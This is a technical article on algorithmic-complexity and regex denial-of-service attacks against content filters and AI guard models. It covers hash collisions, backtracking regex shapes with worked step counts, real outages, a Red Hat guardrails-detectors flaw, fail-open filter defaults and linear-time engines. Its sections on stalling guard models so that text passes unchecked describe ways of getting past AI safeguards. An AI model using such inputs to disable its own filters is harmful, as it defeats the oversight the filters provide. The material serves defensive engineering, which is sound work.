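# Algorithmic-complexity attacks on content moderation and safety filters

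## How a slow input can disable a filter

A content filter inspects a post, message, file or AI model output, then allows it, blocks it, flags it for human review or redacts part of it. Social platforms use filters against spam and abuse, companies use them to strip names and card numbers from documents, and language model providers run them on user inputs and model answers. A filter can be a list of banned words or a guard model, which is a machine-learning model that judges the inputs, outputs or actions of another AI system. In most of these settings, the post does not appear and the answer does not reach the user until the filter has finished its check.

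A filter has to be fast as well as accurate. Several common algorithms are fast on nearly all the text that people write but extremely slow on a few inputs of the same length. An algorithmic-complexity attack sends such inputs on purpose to push an algorithm towards its worst-case running time. It is a type of denial of service, an attack that makes a service unavailable to its users. MITRE, an American non-profit, lists the underlying flaw as *CWE-407* in its public catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry covers algorithms with a worst case that is bad enough to harm a system's performance and that an attacker can trigger, typically with crafted input. These attacks usually use up processor time, but they can also exhaust memory.

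### From upload to decision

A post normally passes through several stages. The filter first unpacks it, which may mean opening an archive, extracting text from a document or parsing the request that carried the post. A clean-up step then converts the text to a standard form, so that two encodings of the same letter count as one, and removes invisible characters. Pattern rules then look for banned words, addresses, account numbers and known attack strings. Engineers write many of these rules as regular expressions (regexes), a compact notation for text patterns. Classifiers score the text for categories such as hate or self-harm, and a guard model may check any doubtful text in context. A final piece of code combines these findings into a decision.

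The stages run from cheapest to most expensive to save money. *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (2026) describes a research pipeline for influencers' posts with the same structure. It strips out quoted speech, applies word rules that cost almost nothing, and calls a language model only for posts that the rules flag. But the rules' low cost describes the average post. Every post goes through the rules, so anyone who can post can reach a slow one. An attacker can also reach the expensive final stage by including a phrase that triggers one of the cheap rules.

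Live systems combine the stages differently. *Case as Judge* (2026) reports that current automated moderation largely uses either language models that apply written rules or classifiers that learn from labelled examples. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter on its Azure OpenAI service, in which classifiers grade both the user's prompt and the model's answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity. The toolkit in OpenAI's *Quickstart* lets developers place checks before the call to the language model (to mask personal data, for example), alongside the call, and on the text that comes back. One exchange with a chatbot can therefore go through filters two or three times, and a single slow pass can delay the whole exchange.

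### How the cost of a check grows

A check's security depends on how its running time grows with the length of the input. A linear check does a fixed amount of work per character, as when a program reads a text once from start to end. The running time of a quadratic check grows with the square of the length, as when a program starts again at every character and reads to the end each time. In an exponential check, each additional character multiplies the work, in the simplest case by two. In the table, all three are assumed to take one millisecond for 1,000 characters.

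| Length of input | Linear | Quadratic | Exponential (doubles per character) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 characters | 1 ms | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| 1,010 characters | 1.01 ms | 1.02 ms | 1 s |
| 1,020 characters | 1.02 ms | 1.04 ms | 17 minutes |
| 2,000 characters | 2 ms | 4 ms | longer than the age of the universe |
| 10,000 characters | 10 ms | 0.1 s | – |
| 100,000 characters | 0.1 s | 10 s | – |

A check's running time is super-linear if it grows faster than the size of the input. Exponential checks are the easiest to notice because they hang on quite short texts. Quadratic checks are more treacherous because they can work well for years on posts of ordinary length, then slow down sharply when somebody pastes in a log file. A quadratic check does 10,000 times as much work on a text 100 times as long. Splitting the text up therefore makes a large difference. A quadratic check that takes 0.1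 seconds in total to process a hundred posts of 1,000 characters each would take 10 seconds to process the same characters in one post.

A few 10-second requests can occupy all of a filter's workers, the processes or threads that each handle one request at a time. In Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, a thread that is busy with one client's request cannot serve any other client. A filter with four workers can do four seconds of work per second of clock time. If a request that needs 10 seconds of work arrives every 2.5 seconds, these requests use 10 / 2.5 = 4 seconds of work per second, which is the filter's full capacity. The same four workers could have checked 4,000 ordinary posts a second at one millisecond each. The attacker can use up that capacity with 24 requests a minute, at a data rate of about 320 kbit/s if each character takes one byte.

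### Crosby and Wallach's colliding keys

Isolated cases of this kind had been documented by 2003, including nested HTML tables that made a browser do super-linear work to lay out the page. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) treated these cases as a class of attack and measured its effects. Their main target was the hash table, a data structure that nearly every filter uses, whether for word lists, request fields or counts of how often an account has posted.

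A hash table stores items under keys and finds them again without searching through all of them. A hash function turns each key into a number, which determines the "bucket" the item belongs in. As long as the keys spread evenly across the buckets, each bucket holds very few items, and a lookup takes about the same short time in a table of a hundred items as in a table of a million. Two keys that land in the same bucket collide. The table Crosby and Wallach describe keeps colliding items in a list and searches it one item at a time. If every key lands in the same bucket, that list contains every item in the table, and each lookup takes time proportional to the number of items.

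Filling such a table is even slower. Before adding a key, a program usually checks whether the table already contains it, so the second key requires one comparison, the third requires two, and *n* keys require *n*(*n* − 1)/2 in total. For 90,000 keys, that is about four billion comparisons. This won't happen by chance, because the probability that *n* random keys all fall into the same one of *b* buckets is (1/*b*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which is one in 10<sup>27</sup> for just ten keys and 1,000 buckets. But an attacker can make the keys collide deliberately if the hash function is fixed and known, the attacker can supply or predict the keys, and the service accepts enough of them.

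Crosby and Wallach loaded about 90,000 short strings into two versions of the programming language Perl that used different hash functions. Version 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds, nearly two hours, to load strings chosen to collide under its hash function, while version 5.8.0 loaded the same strings in under two seconds. With strings chosen to collide under 5.8.0's function, 5.8.0 took 6,838 seconds and 5.6.1 took under two. This reversal rules out the number and length of the strings as the cause. Finding the strings took around an hour of computing, all done in advance on the attacker's side.

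In the experiment closest to content filtering, Crosby and Wallach attacked Bro, a program that watches network traffic for signs of intrusion. Bro normally handled about 1,200 packets per second on the test machine, but only 24 under attack, a fiftyfold slowdown. In a live test, an attack stream of 16 kbit/s, less than a dial-up modem carries, made Bro drop as much as 71% of its traffic. Bro only observes the network, so the packets it drops still reach their destination unexamined. Crosby and Wallach pointed out that this would be a good way to hide a second attack. The slowdown is more informative than the absolute speeds, which were measured on a 450 MHz processor. They had also shortened one of Bro's timeouts to speed up testing.

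They also reported an attack that had only a modest effect. Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, took 14.57 minutes instead of 10.55 to load some 143,000 addresses, or about 1.7 ms more for each. Squid already took over 4 ms per request, so the longer lists added relatively little. A bad worst case in one component does not by itself bring down a service. Another program they examined, the DNS cache djbdns, already limited the damage by giving up on a lookup after following 100 entries. This is an early example of a work budget, a fixed maximum of time, steps, memory or tokens that one request may use.

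The standard repair for hash tables is to mix a random secret into the hash function each time the program starts, so outsiders cannot predict which keys will collide. Perl adopted it, but many others did not. Eight years later, *Denial of Service through hash table multi-collisions* (2011), an advisory from the security consultancy n.runs, reported the same weakness in PHP, Java, ASP.NET, Python and several more platforms. The weakness appeared again in March 2026 in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Node.js, which used a secret for ordinary strings but not for strings that look like whole numbers. *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* (Cheung, 2026) reports that about 2 MB of crafted input could freeze a fast laptop for around half a minute. The flaw affected JSON parsing, and many moderation services receive their posts in JSON. Servers that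 limit the size of a request were in less danger, and Cheung gives the example of a popular web framework with a default limit of 100 KB.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker controls the input's content and, up to any limit the service sets, its length. Sometimes the attacker also controls the pattern. *SlowFuzz* (Petsios et al., 2017) notes that many applications let untrusted users search with their own regexes. A platform that lets group moderators write their own blocking rules gives them the same control.

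The attacker needs neither a botnet nor a fast connection. On one common Java server, n.runs found that a 2 MB form kept a processor core busy for 44 minutes, so sending data at 6 kbit/s would occupy that core permanently. According to *Hash table implementations vulnerable to algorithmic complexity attacks* (2011), the CERT Coordination Center's public notice of the same flaw, the attacker does not need to log in either. Keeping the code secret is a poor defence, and Crosby and Wallach advise designers to assume that the attacker has read it.

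An algorithmic-complexity attack needs much less traffic than a flood, which overwhelms a service by volume and requires the sender to spend resources on every request. Random packets at about 400 kbit/s were as much as Bro could process, but colliding packets overwhelmed it at 16 kbit/s. A limit on requests per minute, the usual defense against floods, may not stop an attack that uses only 24 requests. The attack also differs from provoking false alarms, where the filter finishes on time but gives the wrong answer, so that it blocks harmless posts or overloads human reviewers with flags. An algorithmic-complexity attack can succeed even against a filter that would have judged every input correctly.

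An attack of this kind on a regex is called ReDoS (regular expression denial of service). Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2025) examined 35 research papers on it in *A Literature and Engineering Review of Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)*. They say an attack requires a matching engine that uses backtracking (it tries one way of fitting the pattern, then returns to try the others), a pattern with a super-linear worst case, and a way for the attacker's text to reach that pattern. Almost none of the papers tested whether an attack would work against a real system with its limits in place, and MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation for the general weakness as low. The best evidence of harm comes from accidents. Slow regexes caused outages at Stack Overflow in 2016 and at Cloudflare in 2019, with no attacker involved. Filters are therefore at risk even without an attacker, because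 ordinary use can produce a worst-case input, the input of a given size that takes a component the most time or memory to process.

Ordinary load tests probably won't find a slow input before an attacker does. They replay large amounts of typical traffic, which contains few very long posts and practically no colliding keys. At 1,000 characters, the three checks in the table are indistinguishable. Random test data won't expose the problem either, as the bucket arithmetic shows. Even fuzzers, which generate masses of odd inputs to find bugs, tend to miss slow inputs. These inputs are slow because they make the code repeat work, but Petsios and colleagues explain that popular fuzzers prioritise inputs that reach new parts of the code, without accounting for how many times a loop runs.

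### Outage, delay and unchecked content

When a filter stalls, it can block the content behind it, delay it or let it through unchecked. Nothing gets through if every worker is busy or the process has run out of memory. In other cases, other users' harmless posts are delayed in the queue behind the slow one. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *From Shield to Target* with guard models shared by several AI agents, where slowing the guard for one agent also delayed the others. Content may also pass unchecked, as it did with Bro. The real cases that MITRE lists for CWE-407 include a network monitor that ran out of processing capacity and had a gap in detection at the same time.

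Which of these users get depends largely on what the surrounding system does when a check doesn't finish. A system fails open if it lets the content through and fails closed if it blocks it. Suppose the operator of the four-worker filter stops waiting for a verdict one second after a post arrives. If the system fails open, the attacker's long post is published without a verdict, along with any other post that spent its second in the queue, including those the filter would have blocked. If the system fails closed, the attacker's post is blocked, but so are the posts waiting behind it.

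Some widely used products fail open. Microsoft states that if the Azure filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The response carries the usual success status code, and the only sign of trouble is an error message inside the filter results, which the developer's code must check for. OpenAI's toolkit also continues by default when a check fails to run (the example given is a wrong model name). It then reports the check as "not triggered", the same value that harmless text produces. A stricter setting raises an error instead.

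Sources use "fail-safe" in opposite senses, which can mislead anyone comparing products. OpenAI calls its permissive default "fail-safe" and the strict setting "fail-secure". MITRE's *CWE-636*, the catalogue entry for failing open, uses "failing safe" for the opposite behaviour. It attributes the weakness to a wish to keep the product running and support costs down, and warns that it may give administrators a false sense of security. A buyer who reads "fail-safe" on a data sheet should ask what happens to a post when the check times out.

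## Writing and reviewing regular expressions for filters

One line of regex can match thousands of spellings. Most filter patterns use only a few symbols. A dot stands for any one character. `*` means "zero or more of the preceding item", `+` means "one or more" and `?` means "optional". `^` and `$` stand for the start and end of the text, `\d` for a digit, `\s` for a space or other blank, and `\w` for a letter, digit or underscore. Square brackets list the characters allowed at one position, `[^=]` matches any one character except an equals sign, and `|` separates alternatives. For example, `\d+-\d+` matches two numbers joined by a hyphen.

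How long a pattern takes to run depends on the engine, the program that compares it with the text. The engines built into Python, Java and JavaScript have all used backtracking at some point, though Bhuiyan and colleagues found that many mainstream engines now have some defence against ReDoS. A team should review every pattern as if its engine backtracks, unless it knows that the engine runs in linear time.

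### Counting the steps of a backtracking search

Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic for other companies, published a detailed example after one of its firewall rules caused an outage. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) reduces the critical part of the rule to `.*.*=.*`, which means anything, then anything again, then an equals sign, then anything. Repetition is "greedy" by default. Each `.*` first takes as many characters as it can, then gives them back one at a time if the rest of the pattern fails. On the three-character text `x=x`, the engine tries six ways of dividing the text between the first two `.*`s before it finds the equals sign.

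| Attempt | First `.*` takes | Second `.*` takes | Next character | Equals sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x=x` | nothing | end of text | no |
| 2 | `x=` | `x` | end of text | no |
| 3 | `x=` | nothing | `x` | no |
| 4 | `x` | `=x` | end of text | no |
| 5 | `x` | `=` | `x` | no |
| 6 | `x` | nothing | `=` | yes |

Graham-Cumming counted steps with a Perl debugger, which also counts smaller operations, and got 23 for this text. All four published counts fit the formula *k*² + 7*k* + 15, where *k* is the number of characters after the equals sign (one in this text).

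| Characters after `=` (*k*) | Published steps | *k*² + 7*k* + 15 | Tests for `=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1 + 7 + 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 33 | 4 + 14 + 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 45 | 9 + 21 + 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 555 | 400 + 140 + 15 | 253 |

The last column shows why the number of steps grows quadratically. The first `.*` starts by matching all *k* + 2 characters of the text and shrinks until it matches only one. For each of its lengths, the second `.*` tries every length that still fits. That gives 1 + 2 + … + (*k* + 2) = (*k* + 2)(*k* + 3)/2 tests for an equals sign. For *k* = 20, this is 253 tests, which at two debugger steps each account for 506 of the 555 steps.

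The engine does even more work if the equals sign is missing. Graham-Cumming reports 4,067 steps for a text of 20 x's. The engine tries every division from the first character and fails, then starts again from the second character, and so on to the end of the text. For *n* characters this takes (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)/6 tests, or 1,771 for 20 characters and 12,341 for 40, so doubling the text multiplies the number of tests by about seven.

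Failed matches are the slow case, and they are also the usual one for a filter, since most posts don't contain what most rules look for. A test suite made up only of texts that a rule should catch can therefore run quickly and never test the slow case. The worst inputs tend to be near misses, which fit most of a pattern and then fail at the end.

Making a slow pattern's repetitions "lazy", a fix some engineers try, helps only when a match exists. A question mark after each repetition (`.*?`) makes it take as little text as possible at first. With this change, Graham-Cumming's pattern needs 11 steps to find a match, whether one or 20 characters follow the equals sign. But if a semicolon is added to the end of the pattern and the text contains none, the greedy and lazy versions both take 5,353 steps. Laziness changes the order in which the engine tries the ways of dividing the text among the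 repetitions, but the engine must still try them all before it can report that there is no match.

### Why a repetition inside a repetition is worse

The pattern `(a+)+$` looks for a run of a's at the end of the text. The inner `a+` matches one or more a's, and the outer `+` allows one or more such groups. On three a's followed by an exclamation mark, the engine can divide the letters into groups in four ways: aaa, aa·a, a·aa and a·a·a. Each attempt fails because the exclamation mark is where the pattern requires the end of the text.

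A string of *n* letters has *n* − 1 gaps. At each gap the current group either continues or ends, and these choices are independent, so there are 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> ways to divide the letters. That is about 537 million ways for 30 letters and 550 billion for 40. An engine that could try 100 million divisions a second would need about five seconds for 30 letters and an hour and a half for 40. The full search takes roughly four times as long, because the engine also tries divisions that stop before the last letter and starts again from later letters. Without the exclamation mark, the first attempt succeeds and the search ends.

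The two toy patterns differ in how many boundaries between repetitions can move. In `.*.*=.*`, the first two repetitions share one movable boundary however long the text is, so the number of ways to divide the text between them grows as a power of its length. In `(a+)+$`, each additional letter adds another possible boundary and doubles the number of divisions. Bhuiyan and colleagues draw the same contrast between `a*a*`, which is quadratic, and `(aa*)*`, which is exponential.

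### Four shapes to look for

All of these patterns are ambiguous, meaning they can match the same characters in more than one way. A reviewer can find most of the problems by checking, at each repetition, whether neighbouring parts of the pattern could match the same text. Developers seem able to learn this. *Improving Developers' Understanding of Regex Denial of Service Tools through Anti-Patterns* (2022) derives a set of warning shapes and fixes from a theory of ambiguity, and all 20 developers who used the shapes by hand did so effectively. In a separate test with nine developers, the median rating of how well they understood an automatic detector's output rose from "very weakly" to "strongly" when they also had the shapes. These groups are small, but the second result suggests that a team with an automatic checker still needs people who can recognise the shapes.

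#### Nested repetition

A pattern is suspect if it has a `+` or `*` inside a parenthesized group that has its own `+` or `*`. The toy pattern `(a+)+$` can be rewritten as `a+$`, because one or more groups of one or more a's is the same as one or more a's. A more realistic example is `^(\w+ ?)+$`, meant to accept words separated by single spaces. Because the space is optional, each letter added to a long word followed by an exclamation mark roughly doubles the matching time, as in the toy pattern.

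The safe version is `^\w+( \w+)* ?$`. Both patterns accept only text that starts with a word, never has two spaces in a row and may end with one space. The new pattern still has nested repetition, but each group must begin with a space, which `\w` cannot match, so there is only one way to divide the text into words. The tutorial site Regular-Expressions.info gives much the same rule: nested repetitions almost always backtrack catastrophically unless each alternative in the group has a required start that the others cannot match.

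A pattern of this type stalled part of Wikipedia's moderation in June 2017. The ORES service scored edits with machine-learning models, which took some of their inputs from regexes that looked for insults and informal language. Wikimedia's *Laughing ORES to death with regular expressions and fake threads* gives the regex for Spanish laughter ("jajaja") as `j+[aeiou]+(j+[aeiou]*)*`. Vowels are optional in the repeated group, so the engine can match "jj" as one group or two, and ten such pairs can be matched in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways. Someone added 4,155 characters of laughter to an article with no break before the next word, which made the match fail there. Wikimedia estimated that the search would have taken days. The service's timeouts did not interrupt it, and repeated requests for the same edit tied up about 200 workers one by one.

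The pattern `j+[aeiou][jaeiou]*` would match the same laughter without the ambiguity. Both versions accept one or more j's, then a vowel, then any mixture of j's and vowels.

#### Overlapping alternatives

Moderation patterns often list look-alike characters, so that "sp4m" and "sp@m" count as "spam". An engineer might write `^([a4@]|\w)+$` to accept a word with such substitutions. But `\w` already includes "a" and "4", so the engine can match each through either alternative. Twenty a's followed by an exclamation mark produce 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, just over a million, and each additional "a" doubles the number.

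The rewrite, `^[\w@]+$`, puts every permitted character in one set. It accepts the same strings because the first alternative added only "@". Overlap matters mainly inside a repetition. The alternatives in a plain list such as `free|freebie` also overlap, but the engine chooses between them at most once per starting position, so a reviewer can leave the list alone.

#### Adjacent repetitions that accept the same characters

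The pattern `.*.*=.*` matches the same strings as `.*=.*`, because two consecutive `.*` match nothing that a single `.*` can't. If the rule only has to decide whether a line contains an equals sign, searching for `=` is enough.

An optional item between two repetitions can make it harder to notice that they match the same characters. The pattern `^\d+-?\d+$` accepts an account number of at least two digits with at most one hyphen inside it. When there is no hyphen, the two `\d+` are adjacent and can match the same digits. A thousand digits followed by a letter give 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 combinations of lengths to try for the two runs. In `^\d+(-\d+|\d)$`, the second run must follow a hyphen, and a number without a hyphen needs only one more digit after the first run. Both patterns accept "12" and "1-2" and reject "1", "-12" and "12-", but the number of attempts with the second pattern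 grows only in proportion to the input's length.

Rules that look for several markers in order have the same weakness. A natural pattern for a, b and c with any text between them is `a.*?b.*?c`. If there is no c, the engine tries every b after every a. Regular-Expressions.info suggests `a[^b]*b[^c]*c`, where the first repetition must stop at the first b and the second at the next c. This is a good repair, but it matches slightly different strings. In most engines a dot does not match a line break by default, whereas `[^b]` does, so the new rule can match an "a" in one paragraph with a "c" three paragraphs later and flag a harmless post. Excluding line breaks (`\n`) as well, with `a[^b\n]*b[^c\n]*c`, keeps the original behaviour for text with ordinary line breaks.

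#### Searches that restart at every position

A search with no `^` at the front can begin anywhere in the text, so the reviewer can treat such a pattern as if it began with `.*?` and check again for adjacent repetitions. For example, `\s+$`, which finds whitespace at the end of the text, becomes `.*?\s+$`, and both repetitions accept whitespace.

This pattern caused an outage at Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, in July 2016. ADTmag's *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site* (2016) quotes the company's post-mortem. The site used a regex to trim blanks from both ends of a line, and one user's post contained about 20,000 consecutive blanks followed by more text. The engine started at the first blank, read all 20,000 and found another character where it needed the end of the text. It started again at the second blank and read 19,999, then at the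 third, and so on, for a total of about 200 million checks. If each check takes five nanoseconds, that is one second of processor time.

The post was on the home page list, so every view of the home page ran the regex. The load balancer, which distributes visitors among the servers, tested each server by loading the same page. It marked the servers as failed and took them out of service, and the whole site was down for 34 minutes. According to the post-mortem, the number of checks grew quadratically with the number of blanks, so 1,000 blanks would have needed only about 500,000 checks.

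Stack Overflow replaced the regex with a substring function. Code can remove trailing whitespace by scanning backwards from the end of the text to the first non-whitespace character, so the only whitespace it reads is what it will remove. Funky Penguin's *lazy monitoring breaks stuff* quotes the follow-up list, which included an audit of the site's other regexes and its post validation. If the tool accepts only a regex, `(?<!\s)\s+$` removes the same whitespace. The lookbehind, `(?<!\s)`, allows a match to start only where the preceding character isn't whitespace, so the engine reads a long run once and rejects every later starting point in it after checking one preceding character.

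### Atomic groups and possessive quantifiers

Some regex engines can turn off backtracking in part of a pattern. *Eliminate Needless Backtracking*, a recipe in O'Reilly's regex cookbook, explains that a possessive quantifier matches as much text as it can, like a greedy one, but never gives any of it up, even if that is the only way to complete the match. An extra plus sign makes a quantifier possessive, as in `\d++`. An atomic group, written `(?>…)`, has the same effect on everything inside its brackets, because the engine discards the other ways of matching the group once it has matched.

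RexEgg's *The Explosive Quantifier Trap* uses the example of digits followed by a capital E. On the text "1234", an ordinary `\d+E` matches all four digits, finds no E, then gives back digits one at a time to check for an earlier E, which can't succeed because every character is a digit. The possessive `\d++E` fails straight away, without giving any digits back.

With an atomic group, the exponential toy pattern becomes `(?>a+)+$`, and the engine can divide the a's in only one way from each starting letter instead of billions. On 30 a's followed by an exclamation mark, it reads 30 letters from the first position, 29 from the second and so on, for a total of 465.

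That remaining sum is quadratic because neither construct stops the search from restarting at the next character. A possessive `\s++$` would not have prevented the Stack Overflow outage, because the engine would still have read 20,000 blanks, then 19,999, then 19,998, and so on. A fixed starting point or a test on the preceding character would prevent these repeated scans.

A misplaced possessive quantifier can also stop a rule from matching without raising an error. For example, `\w++ing` never matches, even if it was written to find words ending in "ing" faster, because `\w++` consumes the whole word, including "ing", and does not backtrack. The possessive form is safe if the next item in the pattern cannot match any character that the repetition accepts, as with digits followed by an E.

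The O'Reilly recipe lists atomic groups as available in .NET, Java, PCRE (a widely used regex library), Perl and Ruby, but not in JavaScript or Python. Python has since added atomic groups and possessive quantifiers in version 3.11.

### Checking that a rewrite matches the same strings

Replacing a slow pattern may change what the filter blocks, as the line-break and "ing" examples show. Existing test posts are a weak check, since they rarely contain a double hyphen or a stray line break in the right place. For small patterns, a reviewer can easily compare the old and new versions on every short string made from a few characters: one that the pattern's repetitions accept, one separator and one that nothing in the pattern accepts. Three characters make 9,841 strings of length zero to eight, and a computer can run both patterns on all of them in moments. Any string on which the patterns disagree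 is a short, readable counterexample.

To compare `^\d+-?\d+$` with another pattern on short strings, suitable characters would be a digit, a hyphen and a letter. If a pattern contains dots or negated sets such as `[^b]`, the test characters should also include a line break. If the filter redacts text, the test should compare where each match starts and ends, because two patterns can agree that a line contains a card number but black out different parts of it. Agreement on short strings doesn't prove that the patterns are equivalent, particularly if they count to large numbers, as in `\d{16}` for 16 digits. Such a pattern should be tested first with a small number in place of 16, then in its original form on some full-length examples.

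The short strings test only correctness. Even `(a+)+$` finishes immediately on eight characters, so the reviewer must measure speed separately, using long strings that almost match.

### Who may supply the pattern

Review usually can't protect a service from patterns that users supply, because nobody reads them before they run. Regular-Expressions.info tells operators who accept such patterns to be very careful, because people with little regex experience have "surprising skill" at writing exponentially complex patterns.

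A simpler notation does not necessarily help. The JavaScript library minimatch accepts file-selection wildcards, in which an asterisk stands for any run of characters, and converts them to regexes. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-26996* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, versions up to 10.2.0 turned each asterisk into its own repetition, and running time could grow as 4<sup>*N*</sup> for *N* asterisks, which is about a billion for fifteen. A user who has never seen a regex can therefore create adjacent repetitions by typing several asterisks in a row.

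A more serious case came to light in July 2026 in guardrails-detectors, a component of OpenShift AI, Red Hat's platform for running AI models. The component checks text going into and out of a language model. Red Hat's documentation, *Enabling AI safety with Guardrails*, shows the intended use, in which the calling program sends text with a list of built-in checks to run on it, such as "credit-card" and "email".

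Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154 guardrails-detectors* (2026) describes how the code treated any name on the list that did not belong to a built-in check as a regex, rather than rejecting it, and passed it to Python's backtracking engine. The code did not limit the matching time, the pattern's length or complexity, or the length of the text. Anyone who could reach the interface could supply both the pattern and the text without logging in. The standard container started four workers, so four simultaneous requests could occupy the whole detector indefinitely.

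The effect on users depended on how the orchestrator, the program that receives a request, sends it to the detectors and then passes it to the language model, was set to handle failures. When the detector stalled, an orchestrator set to fail closed made the model unusable, while one set to fail open let text through without that detector's checks.

The orchestrator also limited who could exploit the flaw. The project's maintainer confirmed that end users normally reach the detector only through the orchestrator or another intermediary. Red Hat therefore rated the attack as possible only from an adjacent network and gave it a moderate severity score of 6.5 out of 10. That rating applies to the usual setup, and the risk would have been much greater for an operator who exposed the detector to the internet or whose intermediary forwarded users' lists of checks unchanged. CISA, the American cybersecurity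 agency, recorded no known exploitation in its assessment on the day of publication.

Red Hat fixed the flaw on 11 August in OpenShift AI 2.25.10 and 3.3.6, according to its advisories *RHSA-2026:53261* (2026) and *RHSA-2026:53263* (2026). In July, the company's own entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-15154* (2026), still gave the status as "Fix deferred". MITRE's public record, *CVE-2026-15154* (2026), as updated on 30 September, also lists repaired images for version 3.4 and a corrected version of the open-source code. Teams that built the component from that code need to check which version they have. They can't tell from release numbers whether they had the flaw, because the faulty code never appeared in a numbered release. Red Hat's product took its copy directly from the main development branch.

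A service that offers only built-in checks can avoid this type of flaw by returning an error for any name it doesn't recognise. If customers need their own patterns, limiting pattern length is not enough, because a pattern of a few characters can take exponential time and stall on a text of a few dozen characters. Bifrost, a gateway between applications and language models, also lets customers write their own blocking and redaction patterns. According to Bifrost's *Custom Regex*, it runs them on a linear-time engine and gives up some regex features in exchange, including tests on neighbouring text such as the `(?<!\s)` in the trimming pattern.

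## Choosing a matching engine for patterns, word lists and redaction

With a linear-time engine, a team can skip most of the pattern review described above. For a fixed pattern, one search takes time proportional to the text's length, whatever its contents. But this guarantee covers only a single search, and a redactor has to search the same text many times.

### Following every possibility at once

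Where a backtracking engine tries one fit at a time, an automaton-based engine, a design that Ken Thompson published in 1968, reads the text once and keeps a list of every place in the pattern it could have reached so far. The account-number pattern `^\d+-?\d+$` has three such places: inside the first run of digits (A), just after the hyphen (B) and inside the second run (C). On the text "12-3", the list changes like this:

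| Character read | Possible places | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `1` | A | The first run has begun |
| `2` | A, C | The 2 continues the first run or, if there is no hyphen, begins the second |
| `-` | B | A hyphen can only follow the first run |
| `3` | C | The second run has begun |

C is on the list when the text ends, and the pattern is complete at C, so the text matches. If the text is instead a thousand digits followed by a letter, the list stays at A and C until the letter empties it. By then the engine has updated two places about a thousand times, whereas a backtracking engine has 499,500 combinations to try. The engine does less work because it merges the hundreds of different divisions of the digits that lead to C into a single entry on the list.

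A pattern with *m* places needs at most about *m* updates per character, so searching a text of *n* characters takes at most about *m* × *n* updates. For 50 places and 10,000 characters, that is 500,000 updates. Rust's regex library guarantees this bound, written O(*m* × *n*), for a single search, according to its documentation on docs.rs.

Most of these engines also store the lists they have already built. Once the engine has worked out that a digit turns "A, C" into "A, C" again, it can look up the answer for the next digit. Building every possible list in advance would make the search even faster, but *m* places can form up to 2<sup>*m*</sup> lists. *Regex engine internals as a library* explains that the Rust library therefore builds each list only when it is needed to search a text.

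Backtracking is also safe if the engine never repeats work. Rust's regex library includes a backtracking routine that records each pair of a position in the pattern and a position in the text that it has tried. There are only *m* × *n* pairs, so the bound still holds. Because the record takes memory, the library uses this routine only for small patterns and texts.

### What each engine gives up

Automaton-based engines generally lack backreferences and lookaround. A backreference matches a repeat of earlier text, as in `(\w+) \1`, which finds doubled words. The list of places can't support this because it doesn't record the text matched on the way to each place. Lookaround tests neighbouring text, as the lookbehind in the trimming pattern does. It is easier to support in principle. *RE#* (2024) presents an engine of the same name that supports lookaround and still finds a single match in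 linear time.

The table draws mainly on the review by Bhuiyan and colleagues, who examined the engines of nine programming languages and also discussed Google's RE2 and Intel's Hyperscan. Vectorscan is a fork of Hyperscan.

| Engine | Protection against slow searches | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| RE2, Go, Rust regex | Linear-time by default | No backreferences or lookaround |
| .NET non-backtracking mode | Linear-time, since 2022 | Off by default; lacks the same features |
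| Hyperscan, Vectorscan | Linear-time | Lacks the same features; reports matches differently |
| JavaScript in Node.js | Optional linear-time engine | Experimental; unsupported patterns go to the backtracking engine |
| Ruby 3.2 and later | Remembers failed attempts, by default | Patterns with advanced features have only an optional timeout |
| Java 9 and later | Limited caching | Some patterns remain exponential |
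| PHP, Perl | Cap on the number of steps | The search may stop without an answer |
| Python's standard engine | None | Needs pattern review and an outside time limit |

Bhuiyan and colleagues also tested the defences on 1,000 patterns that detection tools had flagged as slow, with the optional protections turned on. Exponential cases disappeared in .NET and JavaScript but remained in Ruby and Java. Polynomial cases, such as quadratic ones, remained in JavaScript and Java. A Java team should therefore not rely on the caching. A Node.js team needs to know which engine each of its patterns uses, because a single backreference is enough to make a pattern run on the old engine.

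.NET's backtracking engine has a timeout, but it is infinite by default (*System\Text\RegularExpressions\Regex.Timeout.cs*). Python's standard engine has no timeout. When somebody proposed one on Python's discussion forum (*Add an opt-in timeout parameter to re to mitigate catastrophic backtracking*), one reply favoured a general timeout for any block of code instead.

Many filter rules can do without the features that linear-time engines lack, such as lookaround, if ordinary code does part of the matching. For example, the rule `(?<!\d)\d{16}(?!\d)` uses lookaround to find runs of exactly 16 digits. To get the same result with a linear-time engine, the code can search for `\d+`, which matches each whole run of digits, and keep only the runs that are 16 digits long.

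### Redaction and the cost of finding every match

A blocking rule can stop at its first match, but a redactor needs the start and end of every match. Most libraries find them by searching again from the end of the previous match. Each search takes linear time, but there may be as many searches as characters, so the total time can be quadratic in the length of the text.

The pattern `.*a|b` matches either everything up to an "a" or a single "b", and it prefers the first alternative. On a text of *n* b's, the engine has to read all *n* letters to learn that no "a" follows. Only then can it report the first "b". The next search starts at the second letter and reads *n* − 1 letters, the one after that reads *n* − 2, and the last reads one. The total is

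*n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 2 + 1 = *n*(*n* + 1)/2,

because adding the sum to itself in reverse order gives *n* pairs that each equal *n* + 1. For ten letters the total is 55, and for 50,000 it is about 1.25 billion.

RE#'s developer measured this case in 2026 in *finding all regex matches has always been O(n²)* (iev.ee). RE#'s normal mode slows down quadratically here, while its optional "hardened" mode does not.

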